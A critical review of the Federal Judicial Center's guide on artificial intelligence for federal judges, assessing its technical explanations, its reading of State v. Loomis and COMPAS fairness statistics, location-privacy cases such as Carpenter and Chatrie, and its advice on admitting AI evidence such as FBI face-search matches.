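# "An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges" by Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt

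## What the guide is and how it explains AI

*An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges* is a guide of about 100 pages that Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt (2023) wrote to prepare US federal judges for cases involving artificial intelligence (AI). It covers the technology, how it goes wrong, and the evidentiary and constitutional questions it raises. The Federal Judicial Center (FJC), the research and education agency of the federal courts, published it on 13 February 2023. The Chief Justice chairs the FJC's board, but its guidance does not bind judges.

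The authors come from Syracuse University's Institute for Security Policy and Law and work mostly on national security. James E. Baker, the institute's director, was chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces and legal adviser to the National Security Council. Laurie N. Hobart was a lawyer in the intelligence community before she taught national security law. Matthew Mittelsteadt studies AI policy and arms control. Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt (2021) had already published a shorter version of their work, the policy brief *AI for Judges*, with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in December 2021.

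The guide has no legal force and presents the views of three scholars. According to a notice on its title page, the FJC regards the content as "responsible and valuable", but the text does not reflect any policy or recommendation of the FJC's board. Baker and colleagues do not endorse the use of AI in any particular setting.

They open with four questions that every judge should be able to answer in a case involving AI:

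1. How is AI being used in court, or to inform a judicial decision?
2. Does the fact finder (the jury, or a judge sitting without one) understand its strengths, limits and risks?
3. Is the application authentic, relevant, reliable and material, and do the Constitution, the statutes and the rules of evidence allow its use?
4. Did an algorithm, a human or some mix of the two make the decision, and does the record show this well enough for an appeal court to review it?

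The questions correspond to four roles a judge may have. A judge is a gatekeeper, who decides which evidence a jury may hear, and a guardian of the law, above all of the Bill of Rights. A judge may also be a consumer of AI, for instance when reading a computed risk score before setting bail. Fourth, a judge is a communicator, who must explain these issues in plain instructions for jurors and usable precedent for lawyers. The 2021 brief included only the first three roles.

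### Machine learning and the nine takeaways

Machine learning means building a computer system by adjusting it to fit data, instead of writing out every rule by hand. Baker and colleagues divide the data into three sets. Training data are the examples, often labelled with the right answer, from which the system forms its predictions. Developers use validation data to check the model and adjust its settings during development, and testing data to measure the accuracy of the finished model. The division matters in court because a model can do very well on examples it has already seen, so an error rate is informative only if it was measured on new ones.

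There are three common ways to train an AI system. In supervised learning, the system guesses the label for each example, compares its guess with the actual label and adjusts. In unsupervised learning, the system looks for patterns in a large set of unlabelled records. The guide's example is a government searching trade data for signs of sanctions violations. Some of the patterns will be meaningless, as when a program groups photographs of faces by their lighting. In reinforcement learning, the system works by trial and error towards a goal, such as winning a game. Any of these methods may use a neural network, a model made of layers of simple units that each combine numbers and pass on the result. Large networks are the usual example of a black box, a system in which people cannot see how input becomes output, either because the process is too complex or because the owner keeps it secret.

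A chapter of nine "takeaways" turns this into advice. Three of them concern a system's components: there are many AI methods, accuracy depends on the quality and volume of the data, and the algorithm is central. A judge should therefore ask about the particular product, never about "AI" in general. The questions should cover what method it uses, how old the data are, whom they cover, and whether the other side may see the algorithm. Because the owner will probably call the algorithm a trade secret, the judge should also ask what protection would apply if it is disclosed.

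Two more takeaways, both about error, are that AI predicts rather than concludes and that it needs repeated testing. Baker and colleagues illustrate the first with a search engine. Someone who types "Who is my friend George Washington?" gets links about the first president's friends, because the engine returns the pages most likely to satisfy a query and has no information about the user's friend. A face-matching program likewise offers candidates, whereas a chemical test confirms that a compound is present. So a judge should ask for the rates of false positives (an innocent person flagged) and false negatives (a real match or risk missed), and ask whether anyone still checks them.

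The guide's most useful takeaway for a trial lawyer is that humans are always involved. The people who designed the algorithm, collected the data, trained the system and used it are all possible witnesses. The guide rightly criticizes engineers' habit of sorting systems by whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. A driverless car with a safety driver on board can fit all three labels within a minute, so the labels cannot establish who was responsible for a crash.

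The last three takeaways concern whether the system suits the case. AI is brittle, meaning it may fail in circumstances its training did not cover, such as a strange object in the road. It is also nimble, since a car with the right sensors can monitor every direction at once and calculate its braking distance exactly. Finally, it is biased, in a broad sense that includes flaws in design and data as well as prejudice. All nine takeaways are sensible prompts for a judge, even where the technical explanations behind them are flawed.

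### The smiley face

Baker and colleagues build a toy face detector to show how a machine learns. A four-digit code describes each face's outline, left eye, right eye and mouth, in that order. In 1224, the 1 means a round outline, each 2 means a round eye and the 4 means a smile. A single unit of a neural network adds the digits and "fires", or reports a face, if the total is 9 or more. The digits of 1224 add up to 9, so the unit recognises the smiley.

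The next input, 1024, represents the same face with one eye missing. Its digits sum to 7, so the unit fails to detect the face. Training then changes the formula to add 2 to every total, which raises this one to 9. The guide presents this as a simple case of an algorithm learning from a mistake.

But the correction introduces a new error. Face 5002 has a different outline and no eyes. Its digits also sum to 7, so the original unit rejected it, but the improved unit accepts it.

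| Code | Face | Sum | Fires at 9? | Sum + 2 | Fires at 9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1224 | Smiley | 9 | Yes | 11 | Yes |
| 1024 | One eye missing | 7 | No | 9 | Yes |
| 5002 | No eyes | 7 | No | 9 | Yes |

Adding 2 to every total is the same as lowering the threshold from 9 to 7, so the unit makes fewer false negatives but more false positives. It was already a poor detector. If each digit can run from 0 to 9, 9,505 of the 10,000 possible codes passed under the first formula, and 9,790 pass under the second. Nobody in the story notices, because nobody shows the unit anything that is not a face. Real supervised training includes such counterexamples. It is a pity the guide leaves this out, because one more line of arithmetic would have shown judges why it tells them elsewhere to ask for both error rates.

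An odder problem is that the authors add up the digits two pages after explaining, correctly, that they are codes and "represent data, not a quantity". If 2 is just the label for a round eye, an engineer could have chosen 7 instead, and the same smiley would score 19. The total depends on an arbitrary choice of labels and gives no information about faces.

A real system would avoid this by giving each feature its own input, say 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and its own weight, a number by which it multiplies that input. The score is then

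*score = w₁ × outline + w₂ × left eye + w₃ × right eye + w₄ × mouth + b*

where *b* is a constant. (Engineers call it the "bias", which has nothing to do with prejudice.) After each wrong answer, training nudges every weight up or down according to how much a small change in it would reduce the error, and over many examples the weights settle. Suppose they settle at 1 for the outline, 2 for each eye and 1 for the mouth, with *b* at zero and a cut-off of 4. The full face scores 6, the one-eyed face scores 4 and passes, and a face with no eyes scores 2 and fails. Large networks do the same with millions or billions of weights. The guide's "+2" changes only *b*, the one number in the formula that cannot tell an eye from a mouth.

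### Errors that could matter in court

The smiley face does little harm as a teaching example, since court cases are unlikely to depend on it. Some of the guide's other technical statements could mislead a court, and the most serious is the claim that AI keeps learning while it is in use. Baker and colleagues make this claim several times and conclude from it that AI components evolve in ways that "will make fixed case law precedent less useful". In their 2021 brief, they had even suggested that courts may need to re-litigate the same application continually.

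Some systems do change constantly. Shopping recommendations, a favourite example in the guide, may adjust to what customers click. But many developers freeze a model's weights after training and release it, and the weights stay the same until a new version replaces it. The guide's glossary describes this case, in which a "fully trained" algorithm applies an equation it has already found. If a court rules on version 3 of a frozen model in March, version 3 will still be the same model in September. The better questions are which version produced the evidence, whether that version still exists for the other side to test, and what changed in the last update. A judge who believes that every system is constantly changing might excuse a party from producing the model it used.

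The advice to keep testing still holds, but for a different reason. A model that is no longer updated can lose accuracy when the conditions it is used in change, such as when a hospital buys new scanners or a city's population shifts.

The guide also risks misleading readers by confusing accuracy with confidence. An accuracy rate describes how often a system was right over many trials. A confidence score is the system's own figure for a single result, and a confidence threshold is the score above which it reports a result. Baker and colleagues report that the FBI's face-search system was 86% accurate at finding the right person when a search produced a list of fifty candidates. Later they call the same 86% a "confidence threshold", and the glossary describes it as the system's confidence in the individual search. A juror who hears "86% confidence" about a defendant whose photograph was on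 such a list might think there is an 86% chance that the defendant is the right person. Only one of the fifty people can be the right one, so 86% spread evenly over the list is less than 2% for each.

The guide's definition of "parameter" can also mislead judges. In its glossary, a parameter is an input, such as a defendant's number of past offences, and each parameter has a weight. Engineers ordinarily use the word for the weights themselves. A judge who follows the guide and orders a company to disclose its model's "parameters" might expect a readable list of factors and receive a file of several million numbers. The guide also tells judges to ask whether the weights inside a neural network are "known or retrievable". Whoever holds the model can always retrieve them, but it is hard to say what they mean.

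The chapter of takeaways is also muddled about how a trained system handles a new case. It describes supervised learning as matching an image to a database of labelled data, and a tumour detector as comparing a patient's scan with stored pictures. A face-search program does consult a stored gallery, but a typical tumour detector no longer needs its training images once they have shaped its weights. The difference affects what a party should ask for, because the gallery is part of the system that produced the face-search result, while the tumour detector's training data are evidence of how someone built it.

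The guide explains the size of networks less accurately than the brief it grew from. In the brief, Baker and colleagues correctly defined a network's breadth as the number of units in each layer and its depth as the number of layers. The guide instead describes breadth as how widely the algorithm searches, and uses the number of data sets as an illustration, although its glossary still defines breadth correctly.

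The guide's history of AI contains one error with some legal significance. The guide presents AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, as a machine that learned by playing, without training data. But the 2016 program first trained on the moves of strong human players. The paper cited in the footnote, published by David Silver and colleagues in *Nature* in October 2017, describes a later version that started from the rules alone. A reader could conclude that a system built by reinforcement learning has no data set to disclose, which would be false for the 2016 program.

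The guide also wrongly describes Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as weighing every possible move "through to the end of the game". Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), report in *Deep Blue* that a three-minute search covered all lines of play to an average depth of 12.2 half-moves, or about six moves by each player, and followed some forcing lines further. The computer then estimated who stood better, using a scoring function with about 8,000 features that the team had spent most of the previous year designing and tuning. The mistake is harmless in court, but the guide loses a good illustration, because even Deep Blue was predicting.

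Other errors only make the guide a little less credible. It gives the binary form of 1224 as 11101110111010100, which is 122,324; the correct form is 10011001000. It puts new YouTube video at 500 million hours a day, but the 2021 brief's figure of 500 hours a minute comes to 720,000 hours a day.

### What has overtaken it

Baker and colleagues wrote that all AI then in use was "narrow", meaning good at only one or a few tasks. They treated artificial general intelligence, a system that can move between tasks as a human does, as something for later in the century. Confusingly, they also recommended "Human-Level Machine Intelligence" as a better name for AI as a whole, though by their own account AI had not reached human level. For a forecast they relied on a survey from 2015–16, which was already old when the guide appeared. Its 352 respondents, about a fifth of the machine-learning researchers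 approached, gave a 50% chance that within 45 years unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 10% chance that this would happen within nine years.

The leading AI systems are no longer "narrow", though single-purpose tools such as face search are still common. A single model can now write software, translate, summarise documents and interpret images. METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, has found that the length of the tasks such models can complete is growing fast. Researchers also test them on real freelance projects.

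Such systems grew out of large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and produce new text on request. The guide does not discuss them. It came out about eleven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the latest date in its footnotes is June 2022, so the authors had probably finished most of the text by then. This timing excuses leaving out ChatGPT more than it excuses leaving out the technology, which had been public for years. The guide does have one page on deepfakes and a few questions about "prompts", the requests that users type. These include whether the wording could bias the output and whether the user is asking for a fact, a judgment or a prediction, which are good questions to ask of a chatbot.

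Much of the other advice assumes a tool with one job. The guide tells judges to ask what purpose the AI was designed, trained and tested for, and whether the court is using it for that purpose. The answer is clear for a face-search program. But a general-purpose model that drafts contracts, summarises medical records and translates testimony has no single purpose to compare with its use in court, so a judge can learn little about its accuracy on one of those tasks from a figure for another.

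## Bias, sentencing scores and government surveillance

### Two meanings of bias

Baker and colleagues use "bias" as engineers do, to mean any gap between an AI system's output and the desired result. This is broader than the usual legal meaning, which is treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. Some statutes also cover neutral rules with unequal effects, so a company whose hiring program favours one group may be sued even if nobody intended the result.

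They conclude that no algorithm is free of bias on that definition. People choose what the system should predict, which data it learns from and how to measure its success, and any of these choices can skew the output. The conclusion is true but of little use to a judge, because it makes "biased" mean little more than "imperfect". Statisticians reserve the word for errors that lean one way, such as those of a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy. They would call a scale whose readings vary around the right weight unreliable, not biased. A judge needs to know which way a system's errors lean and whom they disadvantage.

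The guide lists eight forms of bias. Its footnotes credit the first six to a 2018 primer on autonomous weapons from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research.

| Form | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Output departs from real-world frequencies | Early COVID-19 models missed people without symptoms |
| Moral | Output departs from legal or social norms | A reoffending model learns from prison data and gives weight to race |
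| Training data | The examples are wrong or unrepresentative | A hiring program learns from years when few women worked in the field |
| Inappropriate focus | The system picks up irrelevant features | A face matcher compares backdrops |
| Inappropriate deployment | People use the system outside its intended setting | A car trained on US roads drives in Britain |
| Interpretation | Users misread the output | Police treat a list of possible matches as an identification |
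| Unwitting human | Designers build in their own assumptions | An engineer's fears shape what counts as a risk |
| Intentional | Someone targets a group on purpose | Chinese security services track people who look Uyghur to them |

The categories overlap, and two of them can conflict. A model that matches real-world frequencies has no statistical bias, but it may match them by using a trait that the law forbids courts to hold against anyone. Baker and colleagues mention only in passing that reducing one form of bias can introduce another, although this point is central to the case they discuss at greatest length.

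### Overfitting and outliers

A model is overfitted when it matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Baker and colleagues imagine a sentencing program trained on past offenders. One of them returns to court for a lesser crime, and the program matches him to his old record and repeats his old sentence. They advise judges to ask whether the defendant was in the training data and, if so, what the engineers did about it.

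Overfitting can also affect defendants who were not in the training data, so a "no" to that question should not reassure anyone much. Suppose three people in a small training set lived on the same street and all reoffended. The model may then treat living on that street as a sign of danger when it scores the next defendant from there. Keeping the training data separate from the data met in use only exposes this problem, although the guide says it generally solves it. If accuracy drops sharply on new cases, engineers still have to simplify the model or find more data.

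An outlier is a case unlike those in the training data. The guide's example is a defendant who failed to register as a foreign agent. A program can learn from thousands of rape cases but very few of these, so if it must give an answer, it might rely on the words "foreign agent" and treat a paperwork offence like espionage. The judge would see only the result. Baker and colleagues suggest asking whether the developers trained the system for that offence, and on how many cases. They add that judges could reasonably be quick to discard an algorithm's result at sentencing, since they can decide without it. This advice is more practical than the guide's list of eight biases.

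### State v. Loomis

A risk score uses data about other people to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. The best-known American ruling on such scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five counts connected to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. He also accepted that the judge could consider the dismissed charges at sentencing.

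The pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe (now Equivant). COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, reoffending, and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, but the prosecutor cited them. The judge mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime, and Loomis's history when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

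Loomis argued on three grounds that this violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure before the government takes life, liberty or property.

1. He could not check the score's accuracy, because Northpointe kept its method secret. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, and could argue that the scores were wrong.
2. COMPAS judged him by data about groups, although he had a right to an individual sentence. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score decided the sentence. As one factor among several, it held, a score gives the judge more information about the individual.
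3. COMPAS took gender into account. The court held that this made the scores more accurate, since men reoffend more often on average, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

The first answer is the least convincing. A defendant can confirm that his file correctly lists twelve arrests without learning how much they added to his score, or whether they should have. The second also leaves a difficulty. The state's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failure under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. On gender, the court in effect accepted a risk of moral bias to avoid statistical bias. It pointed out that Loomis had not brought an equal-protection claim, which would have raised a different question.

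No justice dissented. The ruling allows judges to use COMPAS when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision, and setting the terms of that supervision. They may not use it to determine whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score may not be the deciding factor on supervision either, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Each report with a COMPAS score must also carry five warnings:

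- Northpointe keeps the method secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- Nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- Its makers intended it for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

These rules are hard to follow together. A judge may use the score to help decide whether an offender can live safely in the community, but not whether to send the offender to prison. In practice, a judge who finds that an offender cannot live safely in the community has usually decided on prison. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the rules in a concurrence, writing that a judge may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it.

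Another concurrence, by Justice Abrahamson, deserves more attention from judges, but the guide leaves it out. She wrote that the court repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Yet her colleagues had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief about the tool.

### The guide's reading of the case

Baker and colleagues write that the court "did not affirm" the use of COMPAS in sentencing. In their view, it seems to have decided that any error was harmless, and it added so many cautions that a trial judge could hardly use the tool without risking error. This reading has some support, since the court emphasised that the trial judge gave the score "little or no weight" and would have imposed the same sentence without it.

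But the court held that a judge who observes the limits may consider COMPAS at sentencing without violating due process, and that this judge had not misused his discretion, so it did more than excuse a possible error. The tool's seller, equivant, wrote in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* that the state could continue to use COMPAS to aid judges with sentencing. ProPublica, the tool's most prominent critic, likewise reported in *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) that judges could consider the scores if warnings came with them.

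A footnote in the guide cites three decisions from late 2016, *Jones*, *Spivery* and *Booker*, in which the Wisconsin Court of Appeals relied on *Loomis* to uphold the use of COMPAS at sentencing. They carry limited weight as precedents because the trial judges had discussed the score only briefly or treated it as one of many factors. Still, they show Wisconsin judges reading *Loomis* as allowing courts to use COMPAS under certain conditions.

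Part of the guide's argument also rests on a misquotation. The guide quotes the court as saying that "COMPAS should not be used for sentencing", but those words are not in the opinion. The closest passage summarizes Loomis's argument, which the court rejected. Elsewhere the guide runs two sentences together and drops the finding that the score "was not determinative". It shortens "the length and severity of a sentence" to "the length of a sentence". It also reports, as the court's observation, that COMPAS compares each offender with others of the same gender, but this was the state's claim and Loomis disputed it. Judges should quote from the opinion rather than from the guide's extracts.

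### Why both sides could be right about COMPAS

Two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published a study of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters checked which defendants had reoffended within two years and counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-reoffenders with a medium or high score | 44.9% | 23.5% |
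| Share of reoffenders with a low score | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against black people. Northpointe replied that the proper test was the third row, which shows that a medium or high score was about equally reliable for both groups. The guide discusses the dispute in a footnote, where it gives none of these rates and confuses violent reoffending with reoffending in general. It says that Northpointe contested the finding but doesn't explain why.

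The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the two sides' tests conflict. Her formula is

*FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)*

where

- *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends;
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend;
- *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses;
- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags.

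If a tool with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 scores 1,000 people, half of whom reoffend, it flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders. Since those 300 are 60% of everyone it flags, it must also flag 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%.

If the same tool is applied to another 1,000 people, of whom 30% reoffend, it catches 180 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 120 others. But 700 people in this group do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is only about 17%. The tool is fair by Northpointe's test, because its flags are equally reliable in both groups, but unfair by ProPublica's, because the false positive rate is much higher in the first group. No redesign can remove this conflict while the groups reoffend at different rates and the tool still produces false positives. In the Broward County data, about 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants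 reoffended.

The guide cites a *Washington Post* article that explains this problem, but only in a footnote, and does not explain the problem itself. Instead it tells judges to ask whether a tool has equal error rates across racial groups. When base rates differ, any imperfect tool will have unequal error rates on at least one measure, so a judge must also decide which errors matter most for the decision being made. An engineer could equalize the false positive rates by setting a higher cut-off for black defendants, but the same score would then have different consequences depending on race, which creates a separate equal-protection problem.

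None of this proves that COMPAS is fair, because the figures record new criminal charges, not crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a tool that predicts new charges well will reproduce that difference.

### The case for and against prediction

Baker and colleagues describe the wider debate fairly. Supporters argue that algorithms find patterns people miss, that judges and police cannot predict conduct well by intuition, and that a well-designed tool might be less biased than a person. Opponents reply that the law requires suspicion of a particular person, not of people who resemble that person. They also argue that data on past arrests and sentences reflect past discrimination, which software then repeats at scale. Finally, they say designers favour facts that are easy to record, such as whether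 someone is married, and leave out whether the marriage is stable or whether a mentor is keeping the person out of trouble.

The guide offers little evidence on how well these tools work, though the *Loomis* opinions contain some. In California's 2010 validation study, the general COMPAS scale met the conventional standard of 0.70, on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, but the violence scale fell below it. Justice Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests did as well as COMPAS. That weakens the case for secret formulas, since courts could get similar accuracy from a calculation that anyone can check.

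Predictive policing, which uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols, has the added problem that its predictions affect the records it later learns from. If two districts have the same amount of crime but police patrol the first twice as heavily, they may record twice as many offences there. A program trained on those records will send still more officers to the first district, and their arrests will seem to confirm the forecast. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but the ban does not cover forecasts about places.

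Baker and colleagues recommend that judges corroborate a score before relying on it, by comparing it with the facts as they understand them. This is a sensible safeguard against an absurd result. The trial judge in *Loomis* also said he had used COMPAS to corroborate his findings. But if judges accept a score when it agrees with them and dismiss it when it does not, it will make them more confident without making them more accurate. The guide's advice to explain any disagreement on the record is therefore at least as important.

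### Location data after Carpenter

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to intrude where someone reasonably expects privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in the 1970s in cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers, people lose that expectation for information they voluntarily give to a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to extend the doctrine to phone companies' records of a customer's movements. Baker and colleagues suggest that the decision may be "the beginning of the end" of the doctrine. They reason that if location records worried the justices, the huge data collections used in machine learning should worry them more.

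The holding in *Carpenter* was narrow, however. It covered seven days or more of records and left shorter periods open, although the guide describes *Carpenter* as a case about 127 days of records. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the next major case was about whether obtaining a few hours of data is also a search.

That case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant for Google's data on every phone within 150 metres around the time of the crime. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 devices, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

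Six justices agreed on 29 June 2026 that the police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan, writing for five of them, rejected the argument that two hours was too short to matter, because police could choose any two hours from a nearly complete record. She also rejected the argument that Chatrie had given up his privacy by switching on Google's location service. She reasoned that almost everything people do on a smartphone sends data to some company, and that they do not lose protection "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

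The decision largely supports the guide. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, asked whether the majority meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial". The doctrine formally survives, because the Court distinguished the cases on bank and telephone records without overruling them. It is also unclear how far the new reasoning extends. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, points to *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. That holding is hard to reconcile with Kagan's account of smartphones, but *Chatrie* concerned only location data.

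The Court left the court of appeals to decide whether the warrant was valid. It also did not settle the guide's most troubling example, a network of street cameras with face recognition that can search years of stored footage for one person. Kagan's point about choosing a few hours from a vast archive would apply to such a network. But she also stressed that phones follow people into homes and doctors' offices, whereas street cameras mostly record what anyone on the street could see.

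### Watch lists and due process

The government could also use AI to choose names for watch lists, such as the No-Fly List. Courts use the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide what procedure the government owes people on these lists. The test has three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of error and the likely value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards. Baker and colleagues expect AI to shift attention to the risk of error.

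Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt illustrate the danger of black-box watch-listing with *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014). An FBI agent had put a woman on the No-Fly List by filling in a form the opposite way from what was intended, and the court ordered the government to correct the mistake in every linked database. Investigators could trace that error to the form, but if a black-box system had nominated her, they might never have learned why. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), another court held that people denied boarding must be told whether they are on the list and why, so that they can respond. The guide notes that other courts have been less demanding. In 2021, a federal appeals court found no due process violation where watch-listing had delayed travellers but not stopped them from flying.

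The guide could have made its point about error much stronger with some arithmetic. Suppose a program screens a million travellers, of whom ten are real threats. If it catches all ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it flags about 10,000 innocent people, or roughly a thousand for every real threat. An official could truthfully call the program 99% accurate, but a judge applying *Mathews* would also need to know that almost everyone it flagged was innocent.

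## AI evidence at trial and liability for harm

Suppose a camera films a bank robber, police run the image through the FBI's face-search system, and the defendant's photograph is among the fifty it returns. If the prosecutor wants to tell the jury about this match, the judge must apply several rules of evidence in turn. Baker and colleagues explain each rule and use the FBI system as a recurring example, so this case is a fair test of their advice.

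### Getting the match before a jury

Under Rules 401 and 402, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable, and a court admits relevant evidence unless another law excludes it. The match easily meets this test, because a person on the list is more likely to be the robber than a person picked at random. Baker and colleagues point out that most AI tools estimate probabilities, so nearly all their output will be relevant.

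Rule 403 is a bigger obstacle. It lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweigh its value as proof. The guide warns that jurors may trust a computer's output because it looks scientific, and that a dispute over the algorithm can become a trial within the trial. A judge might therefore let a detective explain how the investigation led to the defendant, but exclude testimony that a computer identified the defendant.

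The next issue is authentication, which means showing that evidence is what the party offering it claims it is. Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has allowed a party to authenticate a machine-generated record with a written certificate from a "qualified person" instead of a live witness. The certificate must show that the system produces an accurate result. Baker and colleagues ask who is qualified to sign it and suggest a software engineer, a design engineer, a data engineer or the company's chief executive, without choosing among them. A records clerk could truthfully certify that a printout came from the FBI's system, but could not vouch for the ranking of the faces on it.

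The guide also discusses whether AI outputs "qualify for admission" under this rule, but that phrase overstates what the certificate does. According to the rule-makers' 2017 note, the certificate establishes only that the record is authentic. The other side may still object that the record is irrelevant or hearsay, or that admitting it would violate the defendant's right to confront witnesses.

Expert testimony falls under Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. The guide prints the text of the rule from before it was amended on 1 December 2023. The amended rule requires the party offering the expert to show the court that the testimony "more likely than not" meets these conditions. It also requires the expert's opinion to reflect a reliable application of the method, which matters when forensic examiners claim more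 certainty than their method supports. For example, an examiner might be able to say that two faces share certain features, but not that they must belong to the same man.

The amendment was meant to correct judges who had been leaving doubts about an expert's basis to the jury. It also made outdated the guide's closing suggestion that judges "may also decide" to make the party offering AI evidence prove its validity. Judges now plainly have a duty to require this for expert testimony, and the Supreme Court had already put the burden on that party in 1993. Rule 702 does not clearly apply when a party offers AI output without calling an expert, and in 2025 federal rule-makers proposed to close that gap.

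### The Daubert factors and the X-ray machine

That 1993 case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, gave federal judges five factors to consider about an expert's method: whether it can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether any standards control its use, and whether scientists in the field accept it. Some states still use the older *Frye* test, which depends on acceptance alone.

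Baker and colleagues advise judges to settle whether the sensor, the algorithm, the training data or the whole system is being tested. They rightly note that testing is easier when the right answer is known. For example, an engineer can put a photograph of a known person in a database and see whether a search finds it. Baker and colleagues consider reoffending scores especially hard to test, partly because prison may change how a person behaves. That problem applies to people in prison, but researchers can follow people whom courts release, as ProPublica did in Florida.

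"An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges" illustrates the value of peer review with a model that Stanford computer scientists built to detect tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The model's results were better than doctors', but outside reviewers, including a researcher named Zech, then found that it was using information at the edge of the image about the type of X-ray machine. Hospitals use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so a portable machine was a clue to disease, and the model raised its score when it detected one.

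A hypothetical example shows why ordinary testing can miss this. Suppose a hospital takes 100 scans on portable machines, 80 of which show disease, and 100 on fixed machines, 10 of which do. A model that ignores the lungs and answers "ill" for every portable scan and "healthy" for every fixed one will be right 170 times out of 200, or 85%. It will do just as well on new patients from the same hospital. But at a clinic that has only portable machines, where 10 patients in 100 are ill, it will call everyone ill and be right 10% of the time. A judge should therefore ask whether anyone has tested the system somewhere other than where its developers trained it.

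The guide offers less on the last two factors. It reports that operating standards for AI were voluntary, and suggests asking whether someone keeps the data current and monitors the system against known results. On acceptance, it notes that many engineers accept face recognition while privacy advocates do not. But *Daubert* concerns acceptance among the relevant scientists, and privacy advocates may object to a system because it works well.

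### What the FBI's 86% measured

The remaining factor is the error rate, where the guide mistakes the FBI's 86% accuracy rate for a confidence score. According to *FBI Face Recognition Technology*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the FBI searched a test set of 926,000 photographs for people it knew were there, and 86% of the time the right person appeared in a list of fifty. The figure is therefore a detection rate, which measures how often the system finds someone who is in the database, but not what happens when the robber isn't in it.

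The chance that a particular candidate is the robber is, on average,

*P = q × 0.86 / 50*

where *q* is the probability that the robber's photograph is in the database at all. If it is certainly there, *P* is about 1.7%. If there is only an even chance, *P* falls to about 0.9%. The list is ranked, so the first candidate is a better prospect than the fiftieth, but the 86% figure does not show by how much.

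The guide also gets the conditions of the test wrong. It refers to "at least fifty" candidates, but police could request only 2 to 50. It says the photographs came from state driver's licence databases. But Gretta Goodwin (2019), in *Face Recognition Technology*, the GAO testimony that the guide cites, explained that the FBI's own system held mainly criminal-justice photographs. Licence photographs were in separate state-run systems, whose accuracy the FBI had not assessed.

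The FBI had not measured false positives either. It originally set a limit of 20% but dropped it because it considered the limit irrelevant to a list of fifty. Justice Department officials argued that the system could not produce false positives because it offered investigative leads, not identifications. Goodwin disagreed, since a longer list includes more of the right people but also more of the wrong ones. She also noted that accuracy can fall as a database grows, because a larger database contains more lookalikes. The real database held about 30 million photographs.

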